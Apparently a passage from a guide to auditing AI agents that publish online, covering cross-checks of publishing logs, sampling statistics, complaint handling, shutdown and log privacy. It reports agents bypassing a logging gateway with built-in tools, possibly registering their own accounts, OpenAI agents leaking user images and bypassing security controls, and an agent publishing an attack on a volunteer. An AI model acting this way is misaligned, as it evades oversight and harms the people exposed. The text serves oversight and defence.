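Sage could have altered the Village's transcripts before publishing them, and Willison had no hashes to check them against. He had little reason to suspect this, because the transcripts made the project look bad and matched Pike's copy. An operator accused of ordering an attack has a much stronger reason to edit the log and would have more trouble proving they hadn't.

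### Why the operator's own log is not enough

Even a large company can miss or fail to disclose what its agents publish. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in September 2026, independent researchers found posts they attributed to OpenAI's agents on at least 12 obscure websites that the company had not disclosed, in addition to the one already known. Later that month, OpenAI announced that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026).

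OpenAI did have logs. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was trying to understand "petabytes of agent activity logs" (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Logs on this scale are useful for answering a specific question, but somebody has to ask it, and in this case outsiders often asked first.

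A hobbyist's log is smaller but can also have gaps. Kodathala tested two agents with a gateway, a separate program that checks and records each tool call sent through it. When the agents kept their built-in tools for files, commands and web access, they used those for the sensitive action and never used the gateway. An agent could likewise publish from the command line and leave a publishing log empty.

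### Comparing the log with other records

An auditor can find such gaps by comparing the log with records that come from somewhere else.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of posts and sent messages from each known account | Posts with no log entry, and log entries with no post | Accounts nobody knows about |
| Network records | Connections to mail servers, forums and web hosts that the log doesn't mention | Usually the text, because of encryption |
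| Stored passwords and sign-up emails | Accounts the agent has opened | Accounts that need no email address |
| Web searches | Public posts from any account | Private messages and pages that search engines don't cover |

The easiest first step is to compare the number of log entries with the number of posts and messages the agent has sent. The second number should come from the website or mail provider, not from the agent. If the log for October has 140 entries, but the agent published 62 blog posts and sent 80 emails, at least two of those 142 items bypassed the part of the harness that writes the log. The auditor can find them by matching log entries to posts and emails by time and text, then investigate how the agent sent them.

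Network records can reveal accounts that aren't on the operator's list. If the computer connected to a webmail service the operator has never used, the agent may have signed up for it. Willison points out that an agent with a browser can register a free mail account elsewhere, which is a reason to check these records regularly. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording how an agent got access to each tool, including whether it created the account itself, which makes an unexplained account easier to recognise.

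An operator can look for an agent's posts with an ordinary web search for its name, its signature and a few distinctive sentences from the log. Volunteers looked for OpenAI's agents in a similar way. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave known posts to his own AI agent and told it to look for the odd names and repeated phrases in them. He was sharing new sites within hours.

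Such searches also produce doubtful matches. Most of the volunteers' finds consisted of only a handful of posts, many had no independent confirmation, and the volunteers could rarely tell which company was running the agents. Anyone can also sign a post with another agent's name. An operator with a complete log can respond to a false attribution by showing that the post isn't in the log and that the agent's computer made no matching connection.

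### How many posts to read

An auditor usually can't read every post, but can use a random sample to put an upper limit on how common serious faults are. If n randomly chosen posts have no serious faults, the 95% upper bound on the share of faulty posts is about 3/n. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial has had.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If a share p of all posts is faulty, the chance that n random posts are all fine is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

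(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. With 100 faultless posts the bound is 3%, and with 1,000 it is 0.3%. For an agent that publishes 20 posts a day, or 7,300 a year, a clean sample of 100 is compatible with up to 219 seriously faulty posts a year, and a clean sample of 1,000 with up to about 22. An auditor who wants 99% confidence has to replace the 3 with 4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other confidence levels.

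These limits assume that the auditor recognises every fault. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harms before being reassured that they found none. If an auditor recognises only 70% of serious faults, the limit for 100 posts rises from 3% to about 4.3%. A false claim of endorsement looks fine to an auditor who doesn't check it, so the real limit could be much higher.

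The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for patients of different ages. This matters for agents that use several channels. If a sample of 100 posts includes only ten emails to strangers, it provides very little information about those emails. The approximation is meant for samples above 30, but the full formula gives a bound of 26% for ten. The auditor should sample emails separately, and start again after a change of model or instruction file, because the old posts no longer represent what the agent will write.

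Random samples often miss rare, severe posts. Suppose five of the 7,300 posts in a year accuse a named person of something serious. A random sample of 100 has about a 7% chance of including any of them. A sample of 1,000 has about a 52% chance, but reading it takes 50 hours at three minutes per post.

The auditor should therefore read every post that names a person, every first message to a stranger, and everything the agent published in the days after someone refused its work. MJ Rathbun's attack would have been in two of these groups. Software can search for these posts and messages. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* calls any automated method for finding patterns in logs a "scanner", and notes that it can run while the agent works or afterwards. Another program can learn what the agent normally does and flag departures from it, such as a sudden run of emails at night.

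The auditor then checks a random sample of the posts that the software didn't flag, to estimate how much it misses. If the software flags 300 of the 7,300 posts and the auditor finds no serious fault in a sample of 100 from the other 7,000, the upper bound on the share of those 7,000 with serious faults is 3%. As many as 210 posts could still be faulty, so the auditor can't conclude that the software has found nearly everything. But a single accusation in the sample would show that the search needs improving.

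### Complaints and corrections

Outsiders will notice some faults before any auditor does, so they need a way to report them. Shambaugh had nobody to write to, so he used his blog to ask everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether MJ Rathbun was theirs. Every post and email from an agent should include the address of an inbox that a person reads. The agent shouldn't judge complaints about its own posts. It also shouldn't act on them, because they can contain planted instructions.

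The operator should also publish a deadline for answering complaints. One day is reasonable for a first answer, even from a hobbyist with a job. If the complaint is about an accusation or private information, the operator should take the post down while checking it and decide within a week. The harness should block new posts about the complainant until the operator decides.

People could abuse this complaint process to suppress honest criticism. A company whose false figures an agent had exposed could complain every week to keep the post offline. The operator can limit this by asking complainants to identify the statement they object to and say why it is false or private. If the evidence supports the post, the operator restores it and takes it down again only if a repeat complaint includes new evidence. Complaints about private information need different treatment, because leaving someone's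 address online for a day can do more harm than hiding a good article for a week.

The publishing log makes corrections much easier. If Heifer International had complained, the operator could have searched the log for its name and found every email with the false claim and every recipient who needed a correction. Without the log, the operator would have had to search several agents' mailboxes and hope that none of the agents had deleted anything.

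Each removal should get its own log entry, with the date, the reason, the person who decided and where the correction appeared. Unreplug and Shambaugh disagree about whether MJ Rathbun's attack was ever removed, and such a record would have settled the question. The operator can publish a short version of the entry, such as "On 12 February we removed a post that made unsupported claims about a volunteer's motives", without repeating the accusation or the name.

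An operator sometimes needs help from others to remove what its agent has published. OpenAI had to work with the hosting companies to remove the 53 images, and had removed most but not all of them when it announced the leak. It also notified dozens of other organisations about separate incidents in which its models may have bypassed security controls or harmed a website. The entry for a removal should list every site the operator has contacted and stay open until each copy is gone or the site has refused to remove it.

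### Shutting an agent down

Telling an agent to stop may not be enough, since it can have scheduled jobs, posts waiting for release and accounts on other services. The operator should first stop the harness and cancel the agent's passwords and access keys, which also stops any copy running elsewhere. The operator should then save the log, the instruction file and the agent's notes to a place the agent never had access to. It is safe to delete the machine only after these are saved.

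MJ Rathbun's operator stopped the agent at Shambaugh's request but also deleted its machines, and with them most of the evidence about who had directed the attack. Shambaugh had asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so that a public record would remain. The target of an attack may want the post taken down and the evidence preserved, and an operator can do both by removing the post from public view and keeping a private copy.

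A second person should also be able to shut the agent down, in case the operator is asleep, ill or, like MJ Rathbun's operator, too interested in the experiment to end it. This person needs to be able to cancel the agent's access but doesn't need to read its mail. A short test will show whether the shutdown works, since a scheduled post that still appears an hour later means the operator has overlooked something.

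### Privacy

A log detailed enough for an audit is also valuable to a thief, because it can contain users' private requests, letters from strangers, the addresses of everyone the agent has written to and sometimes the keys to its accounts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls a complete log a high-value target. It recommends encrypting sensitive fields, letting people open the log only for stated purposes, and limiting how long the records are kept. The harness should never write passwords or access keys to the log, because an auditor doesn't need them.

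The AI Village shows the conflict. Its published transcripts let Willison trace the email Pike received, but they also contained Pike's address, which Willison removed before quoting them. The email's warning about publication came too late for Pike, because the agent had already written about him in public. An operator can avoid most of these problems by publishing a version of the log without addresses or private messages, and showing the full entry only to an auditor or the person it concerns. Ezell and colleagues similarly suggest redacted logs in incident reports and fuller ones for investigators who ask.

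Removing too much information also makes it harder to identify the people affected. Before OpenAI trains models on users' images, it removes the account details. This protects users if the images leak, but it also left OpenAI with no direct way to find out whose the 53 images were.

Operators also have to decide how long to keep the log. Thirty days is enough for an immediate complaint, but someone may discover an accusation only when an employer asks about it a year later. The operator could keep the text, cause and approval of each post for as long as it is online and a year after that, since the text has already been public. After 90 days, it could delete letters and other private material the agent read, unless someone has complained. Ezell and colleagues also suggest keeping logs longer for riskier uses, which could reasonably include writing about named people.

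Deleting part of an entry would normally break the chain of hashes. Kodathala solves this by encrypting the private text and calculating the entry's hash from a code that stands for the text. The operator can later erase the encrypted text and keep the code. The chain still matches, so an auditor can see that the agent sent a message and who approved it, but nobody can read the message.

If a private text is short, someone may be able to guess it and use its hash to confirm the guess. For example, someone who suspects that an agent wrote to a particular address can calculate that address's hash and look for it in the log. To prevent this, the harness can add a long random number to each private text before hashing it, and erase the number along with the text.
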